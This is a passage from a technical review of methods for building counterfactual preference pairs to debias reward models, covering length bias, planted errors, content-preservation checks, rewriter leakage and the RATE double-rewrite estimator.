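The preference for length clearly fell, but 49.3% is about chance, and after training the model scores within 3 points of 50% on every part of RewardBench. A model that had switched from judging length to judging content should score well above 50% on at least one part. Kim and colleagues correctly describe the results as more balanced across categories, but the balance came partly from a 23-point drop on Chat.

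Factuality in RewardBench 2 is the exception, with accuracy rising from 36.4% to 46.1%. On 475 questions, that rise is too large to dismiss as chance, and it is consistent with training on edits that substitute wrong facts while keeping length fixed. But accuracy on Math fell to the level of random guessing. It would also help to know the accuracy on Arena pairs where the longer answer was better, because a model that merely no longer favored either answer would score about 50% there too.

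Results from two other versions of the reward model fit the idea that training overwrote the old preference instead of correcting it. One version started from the base model and trained only on the constructed triplets. It scored 50.8% on the Arena test, as expected for a model never trained on examples in which a long answer beat a short one. The other used LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights in place, and scored 24.8%, no better than before. Policies trained with the fully trained reward models did better in length-controlled comparisons, but those comparisons don't measure how well the reward models judge content.

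A small reward model that starts at 48.6% on RewardBench is a poor test of content-degrading pairs because it has little initial ability to distinguish good answers from bad ones. Crome's results are better evidence for these pairs because it started from much stronger models and kept the original preference pairs in the training data.

### Wrong answers in good style

An older approach uses pairs in which the wrong answer is made to look better than the right one. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) built 8,504 such pairs to train language models that judge answers. They also used the data for a reward model in one set of experiments.

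For 3,062 of the pairs, GPT-4 changed an instruction into a similar one and answered the new version. That polished answer is the rejected one, and the preferred answer is a weaker model's correct answer to the original instruction. These pairs are a harder version of RRM's borrowed answers, because the wrong prompt resembles the right one. For the other 5,442 pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote the rejected answer with a deliberate fault, such as a wrong fact, an omission or irrelevant material. The preferred answer was a reference answer from an existing data set.

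Park and colleagues first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that exploited a particular bias, but it had trouble producing ones that were hard enough. Asking for a type of error instead worked better. They then discarded failed generations and pairs that two judge models both got right, which removed about 60% of the pairs.

Park and colleagues trained a second reward model on the data and averaged its weights with those of the original model. This raised accuracy most on Chat Hard, but also on Safety and Reasoning. The larger gain on Chat Hard is unsurprising, since they adapted their method for producing off-topic answers from one of that test's sources.

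The two answers in each of these pairs come from different writers, so they differ in much more than the error. The better-looking answer is always the rejected one, so the data penalise polish as well as mistakes. This helps when a reward model overrates polish, but it can overcorrect. This penalty may also be why the OffsetBias reward model came to penalise openings such as "Sure".

*Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, includes a prompt for making an answer worse over several rounds. In each round, the rewriter sees the full history and must choose a new way to degrade the answer. The options include content flaws, such as wrong dates and contradictory arguments, and style flaws, such as typos, bad formatting and poor organisation. After several rounds, the answer will probably be worse in both content and style, so a reward model could rank the versions by neatness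 alone.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

A reward model has to catch the mistakes that policies make, which are usually plausible, but the mistakes planted in training answers often are not. In Crome's example, the accuracy edit introduces the claim that greenhouse gases warm the planet by brightening the sky, which few language models would write.

The original answer in that example contains a more realistic mistake, which the oracle apparently didn't detect. It says that cleared land reflects less sunlight than forest and that this causes warming. Cleared land usually reflects more, because forests are dark. Deforestation warms the climate mainly by releasing carbon and reducing evaporation. The accuracy edit replaced this claim with the statement that cleared land "becomes smoother". The resulting pair trains the reward model to score a believable false claim above a silly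 one.

A rewriter can deliberately introduce only errors that it can recognise, and better prompts won't remove this limit. When a policy makes a mistake because a fact is obscure or widely misunderstood, a rewriter of similar ability is likely to make the same mistake.

Filtering removes most pairs with silly errors, because an ordinary reward model usually rejects those errors with high confidence. Some edits are realistic even without filtering, because they resemble mistakes that language models often make. In the Billy Joel example, Kim and colleagues' fact substitution changes a fourth album to a fifth and moves the start of his career from the 1970s to the 1980s.

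Crome's upgrades avoid the problem in another way. The losing answer is the original rejected one, whose faults really came from a language model, and the rewriter only has to repair one of those faults. Srivastava and colleagues don't report training on upgrades and degradations separately, which would be a useful experiment. Upgrades might do better, judging by a result from image search. *RePair* (2026) starts from captions that a search system wrongly ranked first and corrects only the part that doesn't match the picture, for example by changing "skateboard" to "projector". This beat methods that edit captions without looking at the system's errors, and used 26 to 75% fewer constructed examples. The equivalent for reward models would be to collect wrong answers that the model overrates and correct the mistake in each.

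RewardBench 2 is the best available check on whether learning from constructed errors helps with real ones, because the wrong answers in its factuality part come from language models. Crome scored 65.3% on that part, compared with 58.7% for an ordinary model and 55.8% for RRM. It got about 31 more questions right than the ordinary model, so at least some of what it learned carries over to real errors. Crome got about 4 fewer questions right than the ordinary model on mathematics and about 3 fewer on following precise instructions, but these differences could easily be chance.

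### When the worse answer also sounds different

Making an answer's content worse can change its tone as well as its length. In Crome's example, the inaccurate version calls global warming "a simple issue" and the padded version opens with "Sure, I can definitely help you with that!" If such changes recur across the data, a reward model can use them to predict the label.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) deals with an extreme case while teaching facts to a policy. Every chosen answer follows one template and a single model writes all the rejected ones, so every pair has roughly the same difference in style. In some pairs the rejected answer turns out to be factually right, which leaves only the style difference. The method reverses the labels of these pairs and gives each a weight of

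w = p / (1 − p)

where p is the share of pairs with a factual difference. If 80 of 100 pairs differ in fact, w is 4. The 80 pairs push the policy towards the template's style, and the other 20, each counted four times, push equally hard in the other direction. Merely dropping the 20 pairs would leave the push from the 80 in place. Ties wouldn't cancel it at the start of training either, because a tie has no effect while the margin is zero.

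The cancellation is exact only at the start of training and only on average, so training has to be short. It also requires style to differ in the same way in every pair. Crome's edits don't meet that condition, because removing content shortens an answer and padding lengthens it. A single weight for the whole data set would leave both changes in length uncorrected.

A developer can look for such shifts before training by grouping the pairs by attribute and checking how often the longer answer is preferred in each group. The size of the length difference also matters. Park and colleagues found that their judge model's accuracy fell mainly when the wrong answer was more than twice as long as the right one. In Crome's example, the original answer is about two and a half times as long as the version with the emptied table. Dropping pairs like that one would do little harm, because an ordinary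 reward model needs almost no extra training to detect an empty table.

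## Checking that a rewrite kept the content

When a rewriter is asked to damage an answer and changes a little more than it should, the result is usually still worse than the original. Unintended changes matter more in style-only pairs, because a tie label is correct only if both answers have the same content. A language model asked only to shorten an answer or turn it into a list may also drop, add or correct a claim.

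### Three ways a rewrite goes wrong

A fuller answer to the question about ice might read, "Ordinary ice is less dense than liquid water, because water expands by about 9% when it freezes. Some kinds of ice that form under very high pressure are denser than water and would sink." A rewriter told to shorten this answer may well cut the caveat in the second sentence, and the tie label then trains the reward model to give no credit for that caveat.

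A rewriter told to lengthen the answer might add that lakes freeze from the top down, which is true and useful. If the developer labels the two versions as a tie, the reward model learns to give that fact no credit. If the developer labels the longer version as worse, the model learns to penalise the fact.

The third problem arises when the original answer is wrong. Suppose it claims that water shrinks when it freezes, and the rewriter, asked only for bullet points, writes "expands". The pair is still labeled a tie, although one statement is true and the other false.

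Something similar may have happened in one of He and colleagues' examples. A user asks whether a MacBook has three or four legs, and the lower-scoring answer says four. Adding a description of the laptop's physical structure raised that answer's score by 5.73 points, closing most of the 6.73-point gap with the correct answer. The rewriter was told not to fix mistakes or add facts, but it's hard to describe a MacBook's structure without adding facts or casting doubt on the four legs, so some of the increase may come from better content.

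### What bad rewrites do to the labels

Suppose a developer makes 10,000 style-only pairs, labeled as ties, and the rewriter dropped a caveat in 500 of them. Suppose the training data also contain 1,000 content-degrading pairs in which the answer without its caveat loses. Across these 1,500 pairs, the complete answer's average label is 83%, which limits its best reward margin over the answer without the caveat to 1.61. If a checker removes 450 of the 500 bad ties, the average rises to 98% and the limit to 3.71. If the bad ties are the only pairs that involve caveats, the best margin is zero.

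Bad ties can also create a new style bias. Let c be the value of the missing content, b the share of ties in which the shorter answer lacks it, and w the model's bonus for the longer answer. The margin is w in the good ties and c + w in the bad ones. The tie loss is roughly quadratic for small margins, so if other data hold c fixed, the best w is the one that minimises

(1 − b)w² + b(c + w)²

The solution is w = −bc, so if shortening removes content worth 1 point in 30% of the pairs, the model learns a penalty of 0.3 for length. A developer who checked only the length bias after training might conclude that the ties were too strong, when the problem was that the rewrites had removed content.

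Bad edits do less harm when the rewriter changes only the rejected answer, because the chosen answer is usually still better. In *DynaCF*, bad edits can't create false labels, but they can reduce the weight of a good pair.

### Why a checker's accuracy can mislead

If 2% of rewrites are bad, a checker that approves everything is right 98% of the time. A checker that misses half of the bad rewrites and rejects 0.5% of the good ones is right about 98.5% of the time, so high accuracy doesn't show that a checker catches most bad rewrites.

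The catch rate and the false-alarm rate are more useful. The table shows what happens to 10,000 rewrites if a checker catches 80% of the bad ones and rejects 5% of the good ones.

| Bad rewrites at the start | Bad ones missed | Good ones rejected | Bad share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 400 | 400 | 5.0% |
| 500 | 100 | 475 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 20 | 495 | 0.2% |

The checker misses a fifth of the bad rewrites, however rare they are. In a data set of 500,000 rewrites, of which 1% are bad, it would let 1,000 bad ones through. When bad rewrites are rare, most of the pairs it rejects are fine, as were 495 of the 575 rejected pairs in the last row.

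### What the available checks measure

| Check | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-embedding similarity | How close two texts are in overall meaning | A reversed verb, or a lost caveat in a long answer |
| Trained classifier | Resemblance to pairs that its training data call equivalent | Errors that the training labels also missed |
| Language-model judge | The judge's assessment of substance | Small changes, especially if the style sways the judge |
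| Rules about words and numbers | Which words, numbers and code survive | A different claim made with nearly the same words |
| Claim-by-claim entailment | Whether each claim in one text follows from the other | Claims lost when the text is split up, and changes in emphasis |
| Human reading | A reader's comparison of the two texts | Errors outside the reader's knowledge, and rare errors in a small sample |

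**Embeddings.** A sentence encoder turns each text into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. Wu and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.7 for three of reWordBench's transformations: translating a text into Spanish and back, converting it to speech and back, and deleting a random word. If a version scored lower, they generated another, up to ten times. They didn't apply the threshold to paraphrases written by Llama-3-70B, and say these more natural transformations may not preserve meaning perfectly.

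A similarity threshold of 0.7 will catch a garbled translation, but probably not a changed fact. Shen and colleagues' paired prompts, such as the questions about additive and subtractive colours, scored at least 0.75 but had different correct answers. Scores from different encoders aren't strictly comparable, but these pairs show that high similarity doesn't guarantee the same meaning. The score is also symmetric, so it can't show whether the rewrite lost a claim or gained one.

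Kim and colleagues trained a small language model to classify whether two answers have the same content. It labeled about 472,000 of the 474,000 rewrites that were supposed to preserve content (99.6%) as having the same content. It also gave that label to 98.9% of the rewrites that were supposed to change the content.

The first figure could mean that few rewrites were bad, or that the classifier missed most of the bad ones. If the classifier rejected no good rewrites, the 0.4% it rejected were all bad. The same pass rate would result if about 0.5% of the rewrites were bad and the classifier caught 80% of them, or if 5% were bad and it caught only 8%.

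The way the classifier was trained makes the second explanation more plausible. Pairs were labelled equivalent if the rewrite instruction was to preserve content and different if it was to change content, without anyone reading them to check. The classifier therefore learned to recognise which kind of instruction had produced a pair. If GPT-4o-mini often dropped caveats when it shortened answers, the classifier learned to count those rewrites as equivalent. It then filtered the same roughly 945,000 pairs, 95% of which it had trained on.

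The Billy Joel examples show how unreliable these labels can be. One rewrite that was supposed to keep the content adds "showcasing his enduring popularity and influence", a claim the original doesn't make. Almost the same phrase appears in another rewrite that was meant to change the content, so the first addition counted as equivalent and the second as different. A rewrite can also be labeled a content change when it means much the same thing as the original, as in Kim and colleagues' illustration, which turns a negotiation described as a game of chess into one involving careful strategy.

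The classifier may have relied largely on length instead of content. Only the content-preserving rewrites change the length much, so a classifier that compares an answer with its rewrite could use length to tell them from the content-changing ones. That would be a problem for a method meant to remove length bias. The classifier's input was also limited to 512 tokens. With a 50-token prompt, a 400-token answer and a 200-token rewrite, 138 tokens would be cut, possibly including a caveat at the end.

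GPT-4o-mini's rewrites may have been mostly good, but the pass rate is almost no evidence that they were.

GPT-4o checked the rewrites by He and colleagues. It received the chosen answer and the rewritten rejected one in random order, and it judged substance and the target feature separately. Separate judgments are sensible because a single question about overall quality would mix the two.

The judge compared the rewrite with the chosen answer, not with the answer that had been rewritten, so it could approve a rewrite that had gained or lost a claim. For example, He and colleagues illustrate precise statements of uncertainty by adding "with roughly 80–90% confidence" to a forecast of a model's accuracy. Nothing in the prompt supports that figure. Labeling the chosen answer as preferred to the rewrite can still be correct if the chosen answer is better, but labeling the original forecast and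 its rewrite as a tie would be wrong.

The rules kept only about a quarter of the pairs for RM-Mistral-7B, but bad rewrites weren't the only reason for removal. The rules also removed pairs whose chosen answer already had the feature, pairs where the judge disagreed with the original human label, and pairs that were too long.

Style can sway the judge too. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, commercial language models favoured sycophantic answers much more than people did. Such a judge may prefer a flattering rewrite even when asked about substance, and the check would then discard the pair. The remaining pairs would tend to have the least persuasive flattery or a much worse rejected answer, making them the least useful for training the reward model.

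For ties, asking the judge for specific differences is better than asking it to assess quality. A prompt like "Name any claim that appears in only one of these answers" gives the judge less room to rely on a general impression, and a person can check the reply.

*DynaCF* avoids most of these problems by restyling answers with fixed rules. For example, its rules for code shorten only the explanation around the program.

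Its checks on shared words and numbers work because the edits are so restricted, but they wouldn't be enough for a language model's rewrites. Changing "expands" to "shrinks" in the plain answer about ice keeps 15 of its 16 words and its only number, so the false version would pass even the 85% requirement for mathematics. A faithful paraphrase, such as "Frozen water takes up roughly 9% more room, so it floats", would fail because it shares few words with the original.

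Rule-based edits can also damage content. In ordinary text, an edit can remove up to 45% of the words and still pass. For code, one rule removes "unsupported" claims about efficiency, but whether a claim is supported depends on the program. *DynaCF* acknowledges that its edits may occasionally alter useful information.

Adding separate rules for mathematics and code to the general rules raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on RM-Bench from 71.5% to 73.1%. The improvement is small, and better preservation of content may explain only part of it, because the extra rules also changed which pairs the method could test.

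**Comparing individual claims.** A more direct check splits both answers into individual claims. A text entails a claim if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the claim. The rewriter has dropped or changed any original claim that the rewrite doesn't entail, and has added or changed any claim in the rewrite that the original doesn't entail. The fuller answer about ice contains at least three claims: ordinary ice is less dense than water, water expands by about 9% when it freezes, and some high-pressure ice sinks. A version without the last sentence entails the first two claims but not the third, so the check identifies the missing caveat.

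The check must test whether each version follows from the other. If it tested only whether the rewrite follows from the original, any rewrite that just left material out would pass, even one reduced to a single correct sentence.

Entailment models can also learn artifacts, such as the link between negation and contradiction that Joshi and He described. A checker that relied on this link could reject a harmless rewording because it uses "not" and approve a changed fact stated without it. And if the model that splits the answer misses the caveat, the comparison can't detect that the rewrite dropped it.

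**Human reading.** A person who reads both texts can catch all of these errors, but can only check a sample of the pairs. If the reader checks 300 randomly chosen pairs and finds no bad ones, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all pairs are bad. If the reader finds three, the estimate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. The reader needs to know the subject, because someone who has never heard of high-pressure ice may think the caveat is padding.

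### Making errors less likely in the first place

Smaller edits are safer and easier to check. Before rewriting an answer, He and colleagues had a language model quote up to five short phrases that showed the target feature. The rewriter then mainly edited those phrases, and could return nothing if no suitable edit was possible.

They compared quoting phrases with a direct instruction to add or remove the feature, using 50 response pairs. Two language models scored the rewrites from 1 to 10 on whether the feature had changed and the rest had stayed the same. For removing a feature, quoting phrases raised the average score from 7.97 to 9.32 with one judge and from 8.43 to 9.19 with the other. For adding one, direct instructions already scored about 9.4, and quoting phrases made little difference. Removal is probably harder because the feature is often tied to the answer's content.

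These scores are encouraging, but they aren't error rates, and a rewrite could get a 9 and still contain one changed fact. The judges also disagreed most about clearly bad rewrites. When the rewriter made random edits instead of removing the feature, one judge gave an average of 1.82 and the other 4.21.

A few kinds of edit don't need a judge to confirm that they kept the content. Wu and colleagues shortened Python programs with a tool that renames variables and removes spaces without changing what the program does. A developer can also check a rewritten program by running its tests. Removing bold type with a fixed rule is almost as safe.

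### Filtering by model error

The error filter in RRM and Crome selects pairs that an ordinary reward model could learn from. It doesn't test whether the labels are correct, and it can raise the share of wrong labels among ties and Crome's content-degrading pairs.

The filter keeps a tie when an ordinary reward model strongly prefers one of the answers, whatever the reason for the preference. The model may be overrating bullet points, which makes the tie useful, or the other answer may lack a caveat, which means the pair should not have been labeled a tie.

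In the middle row of the earlier table, 9,125 rewrites remained, 100 of them bad. The bad ties contain a real difference to detect, so the reward model might have a strong enough preference in 60% of them, compared with 15% of the good ones. The filter would then keep about 60 bad ties and 1,354 good ones, raising the bad share from 1.1% to 4.2%. The better the reward model judges content, the more the filter concentrates the bad ties. Those ties also have large margins, so each one strongly affects training.

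RRM doesn't rewrite answers, but its filter has a similar effect when a borrowed answer happens to fit the new prompt, as the ice answer fits the question about icebergs. An ordinary reward model may score the borrowed answer about as high as the prompt's own answer, so the filter keeps the mislabelled pair. It drops the obvious mismatches, whose labels are nearly always correct.

RRM's filter is designed to keep constructed pairs that a reward model scores about equally even though one answer is labelled as better. The data that Liu and colleagues started from had been filtered in almost the opposite way. Its creators had removed pairs whose answers had similar scores, because such pairs were more likely to be mislabelled. Keeping the constructed pairs can be reasonable, since their labels come from knowing how they were built, but it becomes more important that the construction is reliable.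 Liu and colleagues list filtering the added pairs as future work.

Srivastava and colleagues describe further quality checks after the error filter, such as automated fluency scoring. Another check is useful at that stage because there are fewer pairs to read and a larger share of them are bad. A content check would be more useful than fluency scoring, since "water shrinks when it freezes" is as fluent as the true version.

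### A checking procedure and what it costs

The costs below are rough estimates for 10,000 style-only pairs. Crome's rewrites cost about $0.0002 each, which is a low-end price for one language model call. A stronger model might cost a cent per call.

1. **Restrict the edit.** Use rules for formatting. For other features, have the rewriter first quote the phrases it will change, forbid corrections and new facts, and let it return nothing. Two calls per pair cost about $4 at the low price.
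2. **Compare what a program can compare.** Flag changes in numbers, names, negations and code. This costs almost nothing, and it narrows down what the later checks need to examine.
3. **Check claims in both directions.** Use a different model from the rewriter, and ask separately whether the target feature changed. About four calls per pair cost $8 at the low price or $400 at a cent each.
4. **Check again after any error filter.** If 1,414 pairs remain, as in the example above, repeating the third step with the stronger model costs about $57. A different model is preferable, because the same one would probably miss the same errors.
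5. **Test the checker.** Give it 200 rewrites with known faults, which a developer can take from the content-degrading pairs, and 200 pairs that differ only in formatting removed by rule. The first group measures the catch rate, and the second shows how often style alone causes a false alarm. This costs at most about $16.
6. **Have people read a sample of the final pairs.** At the one dollar per judgement that Bharadwaj and colleagues paid, 300 pairs cost $300. Comparing claims takes longer than choosing a favourite, so the real cost may be several times higher.

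The first step has the most direct support, from He and colleagues' comparison of rewriting methods. The main reason for the other steps is that the existing checks have weaknesses. The fifth step probably overstates the share of faults caught, because deliberate faults tend to be more obvious than accidental ones. It therefore can't replace human reading.

The readers should record which kind of edit produced each fault. An overall fault rate of 1% could mean that formatting changes are nearly perfect but one in ten shortened answers has lost content. In that case, the developer should drop the shortened answers, or make length pairs only by adding and removing repetition, rather than make the checker stricter for every pair.

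## The rewriting model's own style

A rewrite can spoil the training data even if it preserves every fact in the answer. A language model asked to turn an answer into a list will often also correct the spelling, tidy the layout and swap in some of its own phrases. If a developer rewrites only the rejected answers, these extra changes appear only in those answers. A reward model can then get the labels right by giving low scores to anything that sounds like the rewriter, so the rewriting has replaced one artifact with another. This problem is called rewriter leakage.

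Suppose a reward model gives a 1-point bonus for jargon and neither rewards nor penalizes the rewriter's habits. Every training pair contains a preferred original answer and a rejected rewrite that has both jargon and those habits. If jargon and the habits are equally easy to detect, each update lowers both weights by the same amount. By the time the jargon bonus reaches zero, the model deducts 1 point for the habits.

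Such habits are easy to find. In an example from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o was asked to make an answer about seafood soup more positive and change nothing else. It replaced the opening word, "Alright", with "Certainly!" When asked to make the new version negative, it called the soup disappointing but kept "Certainly!" The word is typical of GPT-4o. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the words that best distinguish GPT-4o from four other chat models.

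### Comparing a rewrite with a rewrite

Reber and colleagues studied the problem as one of measurement. They wanted to know how much a reward model's score changes when an answer gains one attribute, such as length or positive sentiment, and stays the same in every other way. The average of this change over many answers is the average treatment effect,

effect = E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))]

where R is the reward, x is the prompt, and y(1) and y(0) are the same answer with and without the attribute. The data contain only one of the two versions, so the other has to come from a rewriter.

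The naive estimate, which needs no rewriter, is the average reward of answers with the attribute minus the average reward of answers without it, so it mixes the attribute's effect with the effects of everything correlated with the attribute. The single-rewrite estimate compares each original answer y with its rewrite y′, which has the opposite value of the attribute. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) rewrites y′ to change the attribute back, then compares y′ with this second rewrite, y″, instead of with y.

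| Original answer | Single-rewrite estimate | RATE |
|---|---|---|
| Has the attribute | R(y) − R(y′) | R(y″) − R(y′) |
| Lacks the attribute | R(y′) − R(y) | R(y′) − R(y″) |

Suppose bullet points really add 0.2 to the score, every original answer has typos, and the rewriter always corrects them, which adds 0.5.

| Original answer | Original score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | RATE |
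|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with typos | 2.0 | 2.7 (list) | 2.5 (plain) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| List, with typos | 2.2 | 2.5 (plain) | 2.7 (list) | −0.3 | 0.2 |

Correcting the typos makes lists look better in the top row and worse in the bottom row. RATE compares two answers that both have their typos corrected, so the 0.5 cancels.

The single-rewrite errors also cancel if the two kinds of original are equally common, since 0.7 and −0.3 average to 0.2. If a share p of the originals has the attribute and rewriting adds e to every score, the single-rewrite estimate is off by e(1 − 2p). If only 20% of the originals have lists, the error is 0.3 and the estimate is 0.5. Even with equal numbers, the errors don't cancel if typos are more common in one group.

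### The assumptions and the theorem

Reber and colleagues divide the properties of an answer into the target attribute W, properties Z that rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and properties ξ that it might change (such as spelling). They make two assumptions.

The first is that after any rewrite, ξ follows the same distribution, whichever way the rewriter changed W. The rewriter may be erratic, as long as it is equally erratic in both directions. The second is that the reward is a sum,

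R = R₁(x, W, Z) + R₂(x, ξ)

so that, for example, a typo costs the same in a list as in a paragraph.

In the proof, R₂ cancels from the expected difference because the first and second rewrites have the same Z and R₂ has the same expected value for both. This leaves only the change in R₁ when W changes. Because the reward is additive, that change equals the effect W would have had in the original answer. The theorem shows that RATE's estimates are right on average, with errors that shrink in proportion to 1/√n, if the reward is bounded, the answers are an independent random sample, and both values of W occur. This holds for the average effect over all answers and separately for answers with and without the attribute.

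Reber and colleagues describe these conditions as only sufficient. The theorem shows that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer in some circumstances, but it does not establish whether a particular rewriter meets the conditions.

### The experiments

The clearest test uses an attribute that should have no effect. Reber and colleagues measured how the reward model FsfairX's scores for film reviews depended on whether a review began with a vowel. They added typos to a growing share of the words, but only in reviews that began with a vowel.

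One such review, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, then rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again, and both rewrites scored −5.6. For this review, the single-rewrite method estimates that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while RATE estimates no effect. A review without typos scored −5.2, and its two rewrites scored −5.2 and −5.1. Over the whole data set, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as typos became more common, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

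In the second experiment, Reber and colleagues used a small sentiment classifier in place of the reward model and measured the effect of length. They resampled about 9,000 film reviews so that the share of positive reviews that were long rose in steps from 50% to 100%. The naive estimate changed a lot. Both rewriting estimates stayed near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards and RATE's didn't. In the third experiment, they measured the effect of helpfulness on the reward model ArmoRM while making helpful answers increasingly complex. The effect should be positive and constant, and RATE's estimate was again the most stable.

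These tests show that RATE resists correlations planted in the data. They also favour RATE, especially the typo test, because GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos and they stay corrected in the second rewrite.

On ordinary data, the naive estimate of the effect of length was much larger than RATE's for three leading reward models, and Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly a product of naive evaluation. Their printed samples, which give ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers and their shorter or longer rewrites, show how the choice of method can affect the estimate. On average, the longer version scores 0.019 higher by the single-rewrite method and 0.002 higher by RATE. Some of the originals were untidy forum posts with no capital letters, and GPT-4o cleaned them up while lengthening them.

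Eight answers are far too few for an estimate, and a small effect can still be a bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE's double rewrites in their measurements and still found that reward models gave length more weight than people did.

### When the errors don't cancel

RATE's first assumption is strict enough to rule out rewriters that tidy the text more in one direction than in the other. Suppose the rewriter corrects typos when it adds bullet points but not when it removes them. A plain answer with typos still gives the right estimate, because the first rewrite corrects the typos and the second doesn't put them back. A bulleted answer with typos scores 2.0 after the first rewrite, which removes the bullet points but leaves the typos, and 2.7 after the second, which adds bullet points and corrects the typos. The estimate is then 0.7 instead of 0.2.

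It also rules out habits that build up with each rewrite. If the rewriter adds a friendly remark on every pass, and each remark is worth 0.5, the first rewrite has one remark and the second has two. The plain answer then gives an estimate of −0.3 and the list gives 0.7.

Some evidence suggests that the first rewrite changes a text the most. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023), which paraphrased texts repeatedly, reports a marked shift in style at the first paraphrase, generally towards the paraphrasing model's own style. Language models also make fewer edits to text from another language model than to text from a person, a pattern that *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (2025) uses to detect machine-written text. Both findings suggest that a second rewrite makes fewer stylistic changes than the first, as RATE needs it to.

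The evidence is less reassuring on whether rewriters add and remove features equally well. With plain instructions, the rewriter that He and colleagues tested added features more cleanly than it removed them. The instructions for adding and removing a feature can also differ. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to add jargon for "a technically proficient audience" and to remove it so that non-experts could easily understand the answer. GPT-4o could follow the second instruction by simplifying the explanation as well as the words, which may be part of the reason people so often preferred the version without jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to change nothing else when rewriting for length, but they gave no such instruction for jargon.

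They also always added the feature first and removed it second, so every answer with the feature had been rewritten once and every answer without it had been rewritten twice. Starting half of the pairs from answers that already had the feature would have evened this out.

The second assumption fails if typos matter more in one layout than in another. Suppose a list adds 0.2 to the reward for a clean answer, but typos lower it by 0.5 in a paragraph and 0.7 in a list. The list then adds nothing for answers with typos. RATE would still estimate 0.2 because it compares only answers that GPT-4o has tidied, so its estimate would be wrong for the original answers in the data.

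Some attributes don't make sense for every answer. Reber and colleagues describe a neutral reply that asks whether the user wants clothes folded to the same size or perfectly square. After GPT-4o made the reply positive and then negative, it included the phrases "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". A second rewrite doesn't correct this, so they inspected samples by eye and kept only data sets where the attribute was well defined.

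### How recognisable a rewrite is

Leakage matters only if a reward model can detect the rewriter's style. Research on identifying which language model wrote a text suggests it often can.

Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models wrote an answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A simpler classifier that only weighted words and two-word phrases reached 85.5%, so vocabulary accounts for much of the difference between the models. They then had GPT-4o mini paraphrase all the answers. A new classifier trained on the paraphrases still identified the original model 91.4% of the time. With summaries instead of paraphrases, accuracy fell to 58.1%.

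Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, seems to contradict this. Armstrong's classifier was 98.7% accurate at identifying which of seven models had written a passage on financial risk, but only 53.1% accurate after another model had paraphrased the passage and 29.0% after a rewrite in the style of company filings. The results differ mostly because Armstrong's classifier was trained only on original passages, whereas Sun and colleagues trained theirs on paraphrases. When Armstrong added rewrites to the training data, accuracy on the same kinds of rewrite rose to at least 99.3%. A reward model trained on constructed pairs learns from thousands of labelled rewrites, so the higher figures are more relevant.

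In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the signature is superficial. Their classifier identified which of eight model families wrote an answer 81.4% of the time on raw answers and 71.9% after a full paraphrase, where chance is 12.5%. Accuracy fell to 55.9% when they also removed layout, capitals, punctuation and the opening and closing words from the paraphrases. Stripping the formatting from constructed pairs would therefore weaken a signature but not remove it.

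These three studies mostly test whether the original writer is still recognisable after a rewrite, but leakage depends on whether the rewriter is recognisable. Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) tested this directly on mathematics problems in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*. They trained a simple word-based classifier on human-written problems and rewrites of them by Qwen, Alibaba's language model. On new problems, the classifier gave a random rewrite a higher score than a random original 88.0% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure was 80.4% for rewrites by Google's Gemini, which were not in its training data, so different language models share some of the features that identify a rewrite. Words that indicated a rewrite included "determine", "let" and "suppose", while human authors more often wrote "find" and "we".

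How easily rewrites could be detected also depended on the instruction. Rewrites that Qwen made under an unrelated prompt, which asked it to restate the problem for a different audience, were much harder to detect, at 67.6%. When Gemini had changed only a small detail of a problem, detection was close to chance, at 56.2%. Similarly, *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) found that detectors could rank peer reviews by how heavily GPT-4o had edited them, but that lightly edited reviews remained hard to detect.

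Habibullah and colleagues also showed that a model can learn the signature during training. They trained two search models to find a rewritten version of a given problem among 117,088 documents, one on Qwen's rewrites and the other on edits by a computer algebra system. On the easiest test, which used documents written by Gemini, the model trained on rewrites ranked the right document first 62.4% of the time, compared with 17.1% for the other. Its lead fell from 45 points to 10 when the task was to find the same problem printed in another language, with no language model involved. The model trained on rewrites had also learned to score machine-styled documents as better matches. Its similarity scores had an average correlation of 0.17 with style, compared with −0.02 for the other model.

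Applying these results to preference data is an inference. The search models learned to match documents, not to score answers, and people wrote the originals. In preference data, language models wrote many of the original answers, so a reward model would have to tell one model's style from another's rather than a model's from a person's. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that this is possible.

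### Which training recipes are exposed

Leakage into the labels requires two things, a rewriter with a recognisable style and a label that depends on which answer it rewrote.

| Pairs | Which answer the rewriter changes | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Rejected | Rewrite loses |
| He and colleagues | Rejected | Rewrite loses |
| Kim and colleagues' content edits | One copy of the same answer | Rewrite loses |
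| Crome's degradations | Chosen | Rewrite loses |
| Crome's upgrades | Rejected | Rewrite wins |
| Crome's paraphrase ties | One copy of the same answer | Tie |
| RRM | Neither | Depends on the prompt |
| *DynaCF* | Chosen, using fixed rules | None |

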